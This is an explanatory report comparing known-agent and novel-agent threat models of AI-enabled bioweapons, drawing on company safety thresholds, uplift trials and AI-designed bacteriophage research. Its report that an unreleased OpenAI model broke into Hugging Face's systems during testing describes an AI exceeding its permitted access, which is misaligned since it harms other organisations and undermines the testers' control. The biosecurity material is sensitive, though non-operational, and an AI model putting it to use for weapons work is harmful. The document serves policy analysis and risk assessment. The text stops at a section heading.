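# Known and Novel Agents: Two Threat Models of AI-Enabled Biological Weapons

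## What are the two threat models, and where did the distinction come from?

Biological weapons are microbes, viruses or toxins that people deliberately use to cause disease or death. AI could add to the danger by helping more people obtain existing biological agents, or by letting capable groups design enhanced or entirely new ones. Specialists disagree about which effect is greater and which deserves more attention.

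A known agent is one that exists now or once existed. A modified agent is an existing one altered to make it more harmful. A novel agent has properties that no existing agent has. The first threat model is known-agent uplift, in which AI makes a person more likely to succeed in obtaining and using a known agent. The second is novel-agent design. "Uplift" is how much better a person performs with AI than with other tools, such as internet search. A chatbot that only repeats what a search would have found provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

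### Two kinds of tool

The distinction owes much to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, a short paper from Oxford by Jonas Sandbrink (2023), which separated two classes of software. Large language models (LLMs) are general AI models trained mainly on text, such as those behind chatbots. Biological design tools (BDTs), a term Sandbrink introduced, are models trained on biological data that help design proteins, genomes or other biological material. He argued that LLMs would mostly widen access to existing capabilities, whereas BDTs would raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst damage the most capable actor could cause.

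He put the combinations into a two-by-two figure, which assumes that nobody has put safeguards in place:

| | Without LLMs | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| **Without BDTs** | Most people cannot get biological agents, and few actors could do large-scale harm | More people can reach existing capabilities |
| **With BDTs** | The ceiling of capability rises | The ceiling rises, and more people can reach it |

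The bottom right-hand cell is the most worrying because there the people enabled by LLMs gain access to the new weapons that design tools have made possible, as well as to those of the past.

Sandbrink described four routes by which LLMs might lower barriers. The simplest is teaching. Unlike a search engine, an LLM can combine many sources, pitch the result to a beginner and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult whose biological weapons programme failed. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, did not grasp the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it makes, though Sandbrink granted that the cult failed for other reasons too. LLMs might also help with planning, which includes choosing an agent and working out how to get, alter and use it. His evidence for this was thin. It came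 from a one-hour exercise in which students with no scientific training used LLMs to gather information about pandemic pathogens, agents able to spread from person to person widely enough to cause a pandemic. The exercise could not measure uplift because it had no comparison group using the internet alone.

Laboratory work is harder for AI to help with because it relies on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing. Aum's scientist had written protocols for one important step and still could not make it work. Sandbrink expected AI to have little effect on muscle memory, such as skill with a pipette. But he thought an LLM might well supply the small, unpublished adjustments to a protocol that a colleague could explain if asked, and the kind of understanding that normally exists only where people from several specialisms work together.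 He added that even an AI assistant that isn't very good could make the work look achievable, in which case more groups may try it, raising the chance that one succeeds.

The last and most distant of the four is AI that does much of the science itself by breaking a project into parts, running specialist software and directing laboratory robots. Robots would get round the problem of muscle memory. The Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes also had trouble coordinating large teams in secret, which would be easier for a handful of people with such a system.

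Sandbrink described three ways BDTs could increase risk, involving different actors. One is that sophisticated groups might use them to make the worst case worse. Some biologists have hypothesised that natural pathogens face a trade-off between how easily they spread and how badly they harm their hosts, and Sandbrink thought design tools might one day overcome it. He considered terrorism with such an agent unlikely, because very few people want to do it and the design would still require great skill, time and resources, but he counted a threat to human survival among the possible outcomes.

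States are a separate case because their past restraint had practical causes. The United States kept the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops. Iraq never used its own, probably because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. More predictable and better targeted weapons would weaken some of those reasons. Existing controls are also less effective against a design that resembles no known agent. Export-control lists name particular organisms and toxins, and gene synthesis screening, the checks DNA suppliers make on orders and customers, has relied on comparison with known dangerous sequences.

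Sandbrink wrote that the risks were "still largely speculative" and called for carefully designed studies of how much AI adds to what people can do with the internet. In 2023, design tools could make only proteins with fairly simple, single functions and could not yet design whole organisms.

He also thought the two models could overlap. He expected LLMs to make BDTs easier to use, by letting people give instructions in ordinary language and by helping them turn a digital design into something physical. He thought that LLMs given further training on biological data "could become the most powerful BDTs", in which case the two classes would merge. He allowed that BDTs might also lower barriers if their designs came to work on the first attempt, without laboratory testing. His favoured remedy, mandatory gene synthesis screening, would apply to both models because any design, old or new, has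 to be made into DNA, though he wanted the screening tools to improve as design did.

So the type of tool was only a rough guide to the type of threat, and it would become less reliable if Sandbrink's forecast was right.

### From the tool to the agent and its user

In their safety policies, the leading AI companies now distinguish biological threats by how new the weapon is and how skilled its makers are, regardless of whether the help comes from a chatbot or something more like a design tool. The companies use these distinctions to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company undertakes to apply stronger safeguards.

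Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. CB-1, the non-novel threshold, covers known-agent uplift. It applies to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

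The novel threshold, CB-2, applies to systems that "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to "novel development of chemical and biological weapons with potential for catastrophic harm". Anthropic's footnotes limit this to weapons that could cause events with "consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The user is a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. With the model, this team could get all the way from designing an agent to releasing it. Otherwise, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, it would have had to recruit one of a small number (e.g. "hundreds") of world-leading specialists.

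Anthropic's novel threshold, CB-2, differs slightly from Sandbrink's ceiling of harm. A model could cross CB-2 just by giving a team the expertise of the world's best few hundred specialists when it had failed to hire one of them, even if the model enabled nothing those specialists could not already do. The threshold is therefore also about access, but to a higher level of skill. A model could also let those same specialists do something worse than they could before, but the wording does not single out that possibility.

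Anthropic has moved this line more than once. In March 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold for capabilities that could substantially help the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". By version 3.4 the example had become a team with millions of dollars, and Anthropic explains that it means teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. It revised the novel threshold on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic gives no further explanation in the change log. Findings about "the novel threshold" from before that date therefore concern a somewhat different threshold from later findings.

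OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) defines a similar pair of levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is measured against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", for example one comparable to a new agent in the class that the CDC, the US public health agency, treats as most dangerous. The second is that, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention".

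The second way of being Critical doesn't fit the distinction between known and novel agents. A regulated agent is usually a known one, so a model that could make a known agent entirely by itself would still be Critical. OpenAI's general description of Critical is "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent", and presumably what lacks precedent here is the absence of human involvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, while for a Critical one its rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

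These definitions may not last. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It did so because an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing, and because a forthcoming model looked as if it might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still has separate sections for High and Critical biological capabilities, and the company places both GPT-6.2 models at High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the April 2025 definitions are still in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*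 is a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations.

Both companies pair a beginner with a known agent and experts with a novel one, but their lower thresholds differ in scope. Anthropic's covers obtaining and deploying a weapon as well as making it, whereas OpenAI's High level mentions only creation. A model that helped novices make a weapon but not deploy it might therefore count as High at OpenAI and fall short of CB-1 at Anthropic. Neither company gives a number for its lower level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, and the same objection applies to Anthropic's phrase "significantly help".

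OpenAI measures uplift against a 2021 baseline, and Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline for its novel threshold only. Fixed dates are a sensible choice, because if each new model were compared only with the one before it, many small increases in uplift could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold. But this means that a company's threshold assessment and a trial that compares AI with today's internet measure different things, even when both are called uplift.

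### What falls between

Sorting by tool worked reasonably well while the programs that explained biology were mostly separate from those that designed it. It is little help in classifying an LLM that operates a design tool for its user, or one that has become a good designer itself. The type of tool also doesn't reliably show who is using it, since an LLM could help a state laboratory as well as a lone amateur.

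Sorting by novelty and skill handles those cases but misses others. A company's thresholds apply only to its own models, whereas Sandbrink's division at least included BDTs, which he observed that developers in both universities and industry frequently released openly. The paired definitions also mostly leave out two combinations. One is a skilled, well-funded team that wants a known agent. A model that helps beginners might not help such a team, because experts may have little use for the explanations that beginners lack. The other is a beginner with a novel agent, the bottom right-hand cell of Sandbrink's figure, which OpenAI covers only through its clause on full automation.

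The most serious omission is the modified agent. Suppose a trained biologist with modest funds uses AI to make an existing virus somewhat more harmful. This person fits neither OpenAI's description of a novice nor Anthropic's description of a well-resourced team. The virus is no longer quite a known threat, but it may be too close to its parent to be a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". Anthropic specifies how much harm a novel weapon must be able to do and how scarce the expertise behind it must be, but not how far the agent must differ from existing ones. A modified virus with the potential of COVID-19 would probably count as novel. A less harmful one would fall under the non-novel threshold, whose definition could cover it despite the title. The older scheme is no clearer. Sandbrink listed altering an agent among the things LLMs might help to plan, then discussed pathogens optimised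 for harm under BDTs without asking whether these would be altered versions of old agents or new ones.

Both companies require safeguards at the lower level, so the labels may matter little if those safeguards cover requests about modification. For models past the novel threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to "an expanded set of potential use cases", which implies that the ordinary set leaves some uses out. The policy does not specify whether modification is one of them.

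## How strong is the case that AI mainly helps people obtain known agents?

The case for putting known-agent uplift first is that natural outbreaks and past weapons programmes have shown that some existing agents work, so an attacker can use one without the uncertainty of inventing another. Most would-be attackers lack the skill to obtain and handle such an agent. If skill is the obstacle and AI supplies it, AI's largest effect should be to increase the number of people who can obtain known agents.

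OpenAI held roughly this view in mid-2025. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that AI was not yet creating wholly new threats and that the company worried more about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*). He expected some successors to o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, to reach the High level. The company now places its GPT-6.2 models at that level.

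Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives a reason to think skill matters more than it used to. Materials are less of a barrier now that DNA synthesis is cheaper and standard laboratory kits are easier to buy. Like Sandbrink, Anthropic expects AI to help where the internet has not, since a web page is no use to someone whose experiment has gone wrong.

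### The horsepox precedent

By 2016 a University of Alberta team led by the virologist David Evans had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is probably extinct in nature. The work took about six months and cost around $100,000. Tonix, an American pharmaceutical company, sponsored it in the hope of developing a new smallpox vaccine. Evans described the result to a World Health Organization committee in late 2016, and he, Ryan Noyce and Seth Lederman published it in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018.

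Oversight was patchy. WHO restrictions covered smallpox but not its relatives. The United States had a policy for reviewing research open to misuse, but it applied only to federally funded work on a short list of agents. This work was privately funded, took place in Canada, and involved an agent that was not on the list. Evans told the WHO committee that the authorities involved might not have fully appreciated the significance of his team's work.

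Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued that the work lowered the barrier to recreating smallpox because the two viruses are closely related. Koblentz also doubted that the world needed the vaccine. Diane DiEuliis, Kavita Berger and Gigi Gronvall examined the technical side in the journal *Health Security* in 2017 and concluded instead that making a virus of this family was still difficult and would remain so after the details were published. Noyce and Evans replied to their critics in 2018 that attempts to hold back a technology generally fail. They thought governments should regulate its products and prepare for its misuse.

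These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Koblentz and Inglesby worried about what a competent virology team could now do, while DiEuliis and her colleagues pointed out that few such teams existed. Evans had worked on poxviruses for decades, so his team's work showed that experts could recreate a known virus without AI, for less than the price of many laboratory instruments, but did not show that novices could.

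The case therefore supports only half of the argument for known-agent uplift. If neither money nor the rules prevented other people from doing the same, the main obstacle was probably a lack of skill. But a team like Evans's has little need of an AI tutor, so the uplift has to come from helping much less skilled people, and experiments are needed to test whether AI can help them enough.

### Tests and plans on paper

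AI models do very well on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio built from 322 questions, many with images, about problems that arise in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 39.7%. The experts' low average shows how hard the questions are, and both models beat it while getting more than half of the questions wrong.

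A test of the model alone can't measure uplift, which depends on what a person does with the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices questions from eight sets of written biology tasks. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the LLMs did on their own, so they didn't make full use of the models' ability.

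Anthropic's planning trial of May 2025 came closer to the real threat. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff from Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group scored 25%. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points, or 2.53 times as high. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 1.70 times as high as the internet group. Anthropic's summary does not give the number of participants.

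Anthropic had set its threshold for requiring stronger safeguards at 2.8 times the control score. The control score was 25%, so the threshold was 70%, which is well within the margin of error around Opus 4's 63%. The trial therefore could not show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, and Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Every participant's plan, including those that scored higher, contained at least one critical failure, meaning an error serious enough to stop the plan from working. Anthropic reports that participants with Claude made substantially fewer of these errors, but a single one is enough to make a plan fail. The rubric gave credit for partial progress, which might be useless in practice, or very useful if the attacker has time to find and correct the mistakes.

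The evidence from human trials also lags behind the technology. In February 2026, Anthropic was using the Opus 4 result as a proxy for Opus 4.6, a much later model. It reserves these expensive trials for models behind the frontier, where it needs to decide whether lighter safeguards are enough. That is a reasonable use of safety money, but it leaves the public without a measurement for the most capable models.

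### The laboratory trial

For several years, nobody had run a sizeable laboratory test with novices. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic procedures. It saw no sign of uplift, but this was partly because everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus LLMs. Participants had eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to complete five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or gave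 them a protocol. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The LLM group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. These initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added partway through. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, funded the trial. They advised on the design but had no authority over it.

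On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people in the LLM group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), and the LLM group also finished this task about six days sooner.

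Because so few participants finished, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs make success less likely, to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

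So the trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, and weak evidence for a modest one. How much a modest effect matters is debatable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, is not very worried by a figure like 1.42. He worries about AI that speeds work up about tenfold or more, or that lets people do things they otherwise couldn't do at all. In the trial, 5.2% of people completed the central tasks with AI, but a similar share completed them without it.

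The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions, limits that a determined attacker would not have.

### Tacit knowledge or bad advice?

The traditional explanation for why models that outscore virologists on written tests make so little difference in the lab is tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even well-funded state programmes struggled because the necessary skill belonged to particular people and teams and was hard to pass on in documents. If she is right, a chatbot's instructions have the same limitation.

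Some of the trial's results fit this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, presumably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. The LLM group's confidence in their assistants fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that an LLM would have helped.

Other results don't fit it well. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, both textbook examples of tacit knowledge. Yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. The LLM group had more trouble assembling DNA, a task that depends heavily on information, and the models often gave wrong answers that a novice would have difficulty recognizing.

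In November, SecureBio and the research institute RAND followed this up with an analysis of the participants' conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They found that the LLMs frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that 2026 models are more accurate and make some of the choices correctly that the 2025 models got wrong.

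If mistaken advice held the LLM group back, the same trial with today's models could come out quite differently, because better models can give better advice. They may do little to help people with poor lab technique. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has some stake in the idea that performance on written tests carries over to lab work, but its explanation is easy to check by running the trial again.

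Hong and colleagues also suggest that the novices may have used the models poorly. Experts wrote the questions in tests such as SecureBio's in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask. Four in ten of the LLM group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the LLMs more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less, so asking more questions would probably not be enough, and novices might need to ask better ones.

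### Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed

In August 2026, without waiting for a repeat of the trial, Anthropic said it was now acting as though its models had crossed the non-novel threshold, CB-1, according to a summary on the investment platform Webull. It did not say the same about the novel threshold, CB-2. Anthropic may have reached its judgement on CB-1 earlier, since the news site gentic.news reports that it had already found the threshold met in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which came out before the August report.

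"Acting as though" describes a decision about safeguards, which a company can sensibly make without knowing whether a novice could succeed. Anthropic had been doing something similar since May 2025, when it added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background. The newer position is firmer because it treats the models, for practical purposes, as having crossed that threshold. But it is not a measurement of what novices can do, so it does not prove that they can now make biological weapons.

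Anthropic's risk ratings also need careful interpretation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic has raised its rating for February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Anthropic made the change after finding a gap in its safeguards, so it isn't new evidence about how capable the models were. Mowshowitz reports that the August rating for biological risk was low but not negligible.

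If anything, evidence from actual misuse points towards more skilled users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reported in September that the people Anthropic had blocked were scientists. The company's threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026, and none of its biological cases involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so we can't infer from them what is typical, but they are evidence that novices are not the only users to watch.

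### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the sceptical position, though parts of it now seem dated. They reviewed the research then available and found it immature, often speculative, and not always open about its methods. They concluded from this evidence that existing LLMs posed no immediate biological risk. They also objected to treating access to information as access to a weapon, because an attacker still has to get materials, do the laboratory work and carry out the attack.

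The experiments of the time supported them. In 2023, Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND had teams plan biological attacks with and without LLMs, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

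Anthropic replies that the models have changed. Its planning trial was similar in design to RAND's but used a model from 2025 instead of one from 2023, and the model made a large difference. This answers the claim that LLMs add nothing to an internet search, at least for planning. It does not address the objection about the other steps in the chain. The best support for that objection so far is the laboratory trial, which came more than a year after Peppin and colleagues wrote.

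The sceptics' case is weaker if they treat the laboratory result as settled, because it applies to one set of models that are already old. Some people may also benefit even if the average effect is small. A terrorist group needs only one person to succeed, and a trial of 153 people provides little evidence about the most able or persistent person in a population of millions.

### What would it mean in deaths?

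In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to turn this kind of evidence into a number. He wrote the paper at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, and was later a senior author of the laboratory trial. He considered only one scenario, in which an individual or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He excluded attacks by states or with agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax.

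His model multiplies estimates of how many people have the resources and skill to make a virus without being stopped, what share of them would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people that epidemic would kill. He then asks what would change if a future AI system passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI would have to enable a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, it would have to help people draw up attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory.

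Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| | Without such AI | If AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
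| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

These are averages over many possible years. In most of them nobody would die, and in a very few the deaths would run into the millions. Righetti's upper figure for the AI case is about 250 times his lower one, so the central estimate of 14,000 deserves little weight by itself. The increase comes mainly from the number of people able to make a virus, which rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The risk grows by a smaller factor because he thinks the newcomers are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. That judgement rests on very few historical cases. Mowshowitz similarly expects AI to make an attack possible well before anyone carries one out, because so few people want to.

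The estimates are also conditional, and the published trials do not show that the models of mid-2025 met the conditions. Plans in Anthropic's trial still had critical failures. In the laboratory trial, the LLM group did no better than the internet group on the central tasks, while Righetti's test requires a gain of ten percentage points. But the trial does not quite rule out a gain that large. The upper end of its confidence interval is 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 17%, a gain of nearly eleven points, though the tasks were easier than making influenza.

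Righetti also considered AI that helps people identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic, either by spreading existing sensitive knowledge or by discovering something new. Adding this ability to the other two raises his estimate to 50,000 expected deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000. Only the part of that increase that comes from spreading existing knowledge would count as known-agent uplift.

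## How strong is the case that AI will enable enhanced or new agents?

The case for prioritising novel-agent design rests more on how bad an attack could be than on how many people could attempt one. Evolution shaped natural pathogens to reproduce, and the harm they do is mostly a by-product. Someone who wanted to cause harm might therefore be able to design something worse, and existing vaccines, tests and immunity might not work against it. Building it would take specialists and a well-equipped laboratory, so state programmes and skilled groups would benefit first.

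AI can enable enhanced or new agents only if an agent worse than nature's is biologically possible, AI is able to find it, and people who can build it want it. Even those who take this threat seriously often place it further in the future. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats lower barriers as the most immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design as the gravest long-term risk. It adds that viruses are already a concern because their genomes are short and comparatively easy to make.

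### Can anyone do worse than nature?

The main biological reason for doubt is a hypothesised trade-off between transmissibility and virulence. A virus that quickly kills its host or confines them to bed has fewer chances to infect others, so over many generations selection should favour strains that spread well, even if they do less harm. Sandbrink thought design tools might one day overcome this trade-off.

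Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes at length from an essay by Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses computationally and builds AI systems for protein design. Wilke uses influenza as an example. Seasonal flu infects the upper airways and passes easily between people. H5N1 bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes the disease more severe but limits its spread.

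The argument for novel-agent design requires the trade-off between a virus's severity and its spread to be both real and escapable. It has to be real to explain why nature hasn't already produced the worst case. If it only reflects what natural selection rewards, a designer who doesn't care whether the virus survives in the long run can ignore it. But if the features that make a virus severe also stop it spreading, no designer can escape the trade-off, however good the software. Wilke thinks the constraint is of this stricter kind and sees no good reason to expect AI to overcome it.

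Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people it infected and still spread for centuries, so the trade-off between lethality and transmissibility is at most a tendency with exceptions. But smallpox is also a known agent, so it is as good a reason to worry about recreating old viruses as about designing new ones.

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, takes the opposite view to Wilke. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, he said that "we can do worse than nature", just as engineers make materials stronger than any natural one. The comparison makes a worse pathogen seem possible in principle, but it is less helpful for understanding how anyone would develop one, because nobody can repeatedly test how a virus spreads through a human population the way engineers can test a new alloy.

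An attacker may not need to overcome the trade-off. Wilke describes COVID-19 as close to ideal for causing deaths worldwide, because it was severe enough to kill millions and mild enough for many people to ignore. He doubts that a designed virus could do more damage, but Anthropic's novel threshold requires only consequences comparable to COVID-19. The trade-off therefore matters most to whether a designed pathogen could end civilisation, and much less to whether one could cause a catastrophe. Wilke argues that designing a virus that could cause one is virtually impossible today, because nobody has done the basic science and AI can't replace the experiments. He accepts that an AI-designed agent might one day kill hundreds or a few thousand people, but thinks an attack that kills millions is at least a few decades away.

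### What design tools could do in March 2025

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is the most thorough official assessment of what AI can design. Its committee asked how much AI adds to three tasks of increasing difficulty. AI tools could already design single molecules, including toxins, but the committee expected the harm from toxins to be local because they don't reproduce or spread from person to person.

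Modifying an existing pathogen to make it more virulent was harder. Tools might be able to model some very specific features linked to virulence, but they had too little data, and virulence depends on many interacting parts of the virus and its host. The committee considered this ability limited but not absent. Creating a new virus was the hardest task. The committee concluded that no available tool could do it and knew of no dataset that could train one.

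It also found that AI helps most with ideas and designs and does not necessarily make the physical work easier. Someone still has to build a design and test it.

### The AI-designed bacteriophages

Six months later, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, posted a preprint that cast doubt on the third of those findings. *Science* published the work on 6 August 2026. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI models trained on DNA instead of text to write the complete genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Their template was ΦX174, a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli* and that biologists have studied for almost a century. It has 11 genes and fewer than 6,000 letters of DNA, compared with about three billion letters in the human genome.

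The researchers made 285 of the model's most promising designs. Sixteen, or about 6%, produced working viruses, according to Zimmer (2026) in the *New York Times*. Some multiplied faster than ΦX174. A mixture of the 16 also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, which is the medical purpose of the work, according to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026).

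These viruses belong somewhere between a modified agent and a novel one. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* that they are more than 90% similar to natural ones. Yet according to *AI Generates Viral Genomes*, many are no more than 95% identical to any natural virus, which conventionally marks a new species. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not part of the team, told Zimmer that the viruses were more than "sickly versions of stuff that already exists" but relied on the same underlying biology as their natural relatives.

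Evolution may also partly explain why the phages worked. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Jackson, who leads a phage research group at Waikato University, pointed out that half of the working phages had acquired mutations, which suggests that natural selection helped improve the designs.

The study only partly supersedes the National Academies' finding. AI has now written whole viral genomes that work, but it did so by varying a natural template, and the committee may have meant something more original. The committee also suggested events that should prompt a reassessment of the risk, including a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to reproduce. One success in every 18 attempts is not very predictable, but it is close enough that the reassessment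 now seems due.

### What the phages imply about human pathogens

The researchers excluded viruses that infect humans from the model's training data, along with similar viruses of other animals, plants and fungi. The experiment therefore could not show whether the approach works for human pathogens. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, told the Science Media Centre that nobody had yet used the method to make one.

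There are reasons to expect a pandemic pathogen to be harder to design than a phage. A phage either kills the bacteria in a dish or doesn't, so the team could see which designs had worked. A pandemic pathogen has to survive a human immune system and pass from person to person, which can't be tested in a dish. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, thought the risk from such models was lower than from ordinary LLMs, because researchers have to test the designs one at a time and most of them fail. He also doubted that the success rate would rise sharply, because biological data is limited.

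Thomas Inglesby, who had criticised the horsepox work, and Moritz Hanke, his colleague at Johns Hopkins, were more worried. In a commentary that *Science* published with the study, they called the exclusion of human viruses commendable, but warned that other people might be less careful and could partly reverse it. They said it was an open question how easily this could be done and how much effect it would have. According to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, they wrote that the question is "no longer whether generative viral genome design will exist" but whether society can build adequate oversight. Hanke told Zimmer that a new policy from the US National Institutes of Health bars experiments that make biological agents more harmful, but mostly leaves out work done only on a computer. Experts also don't agree on how to judge the danger of a virus that has never existed.

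Inglesby and Hanke are right that the precaution was voluntary. But they are concerned about what the method might do if somebody trained it differently, and the experiment provides no evidence either way. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers don't know how training data translate into capability, or how quickly an early ability to design viruses would become a complete one.

Brian Hie, the study's senior author, has made the Evo 2 model free for anyone to download. He defends this partly by arguing that existing pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. He has an obvious interest in defending the release, but his argument is reasonable for now because most of the designs fail.

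### Three readings of the same evidence

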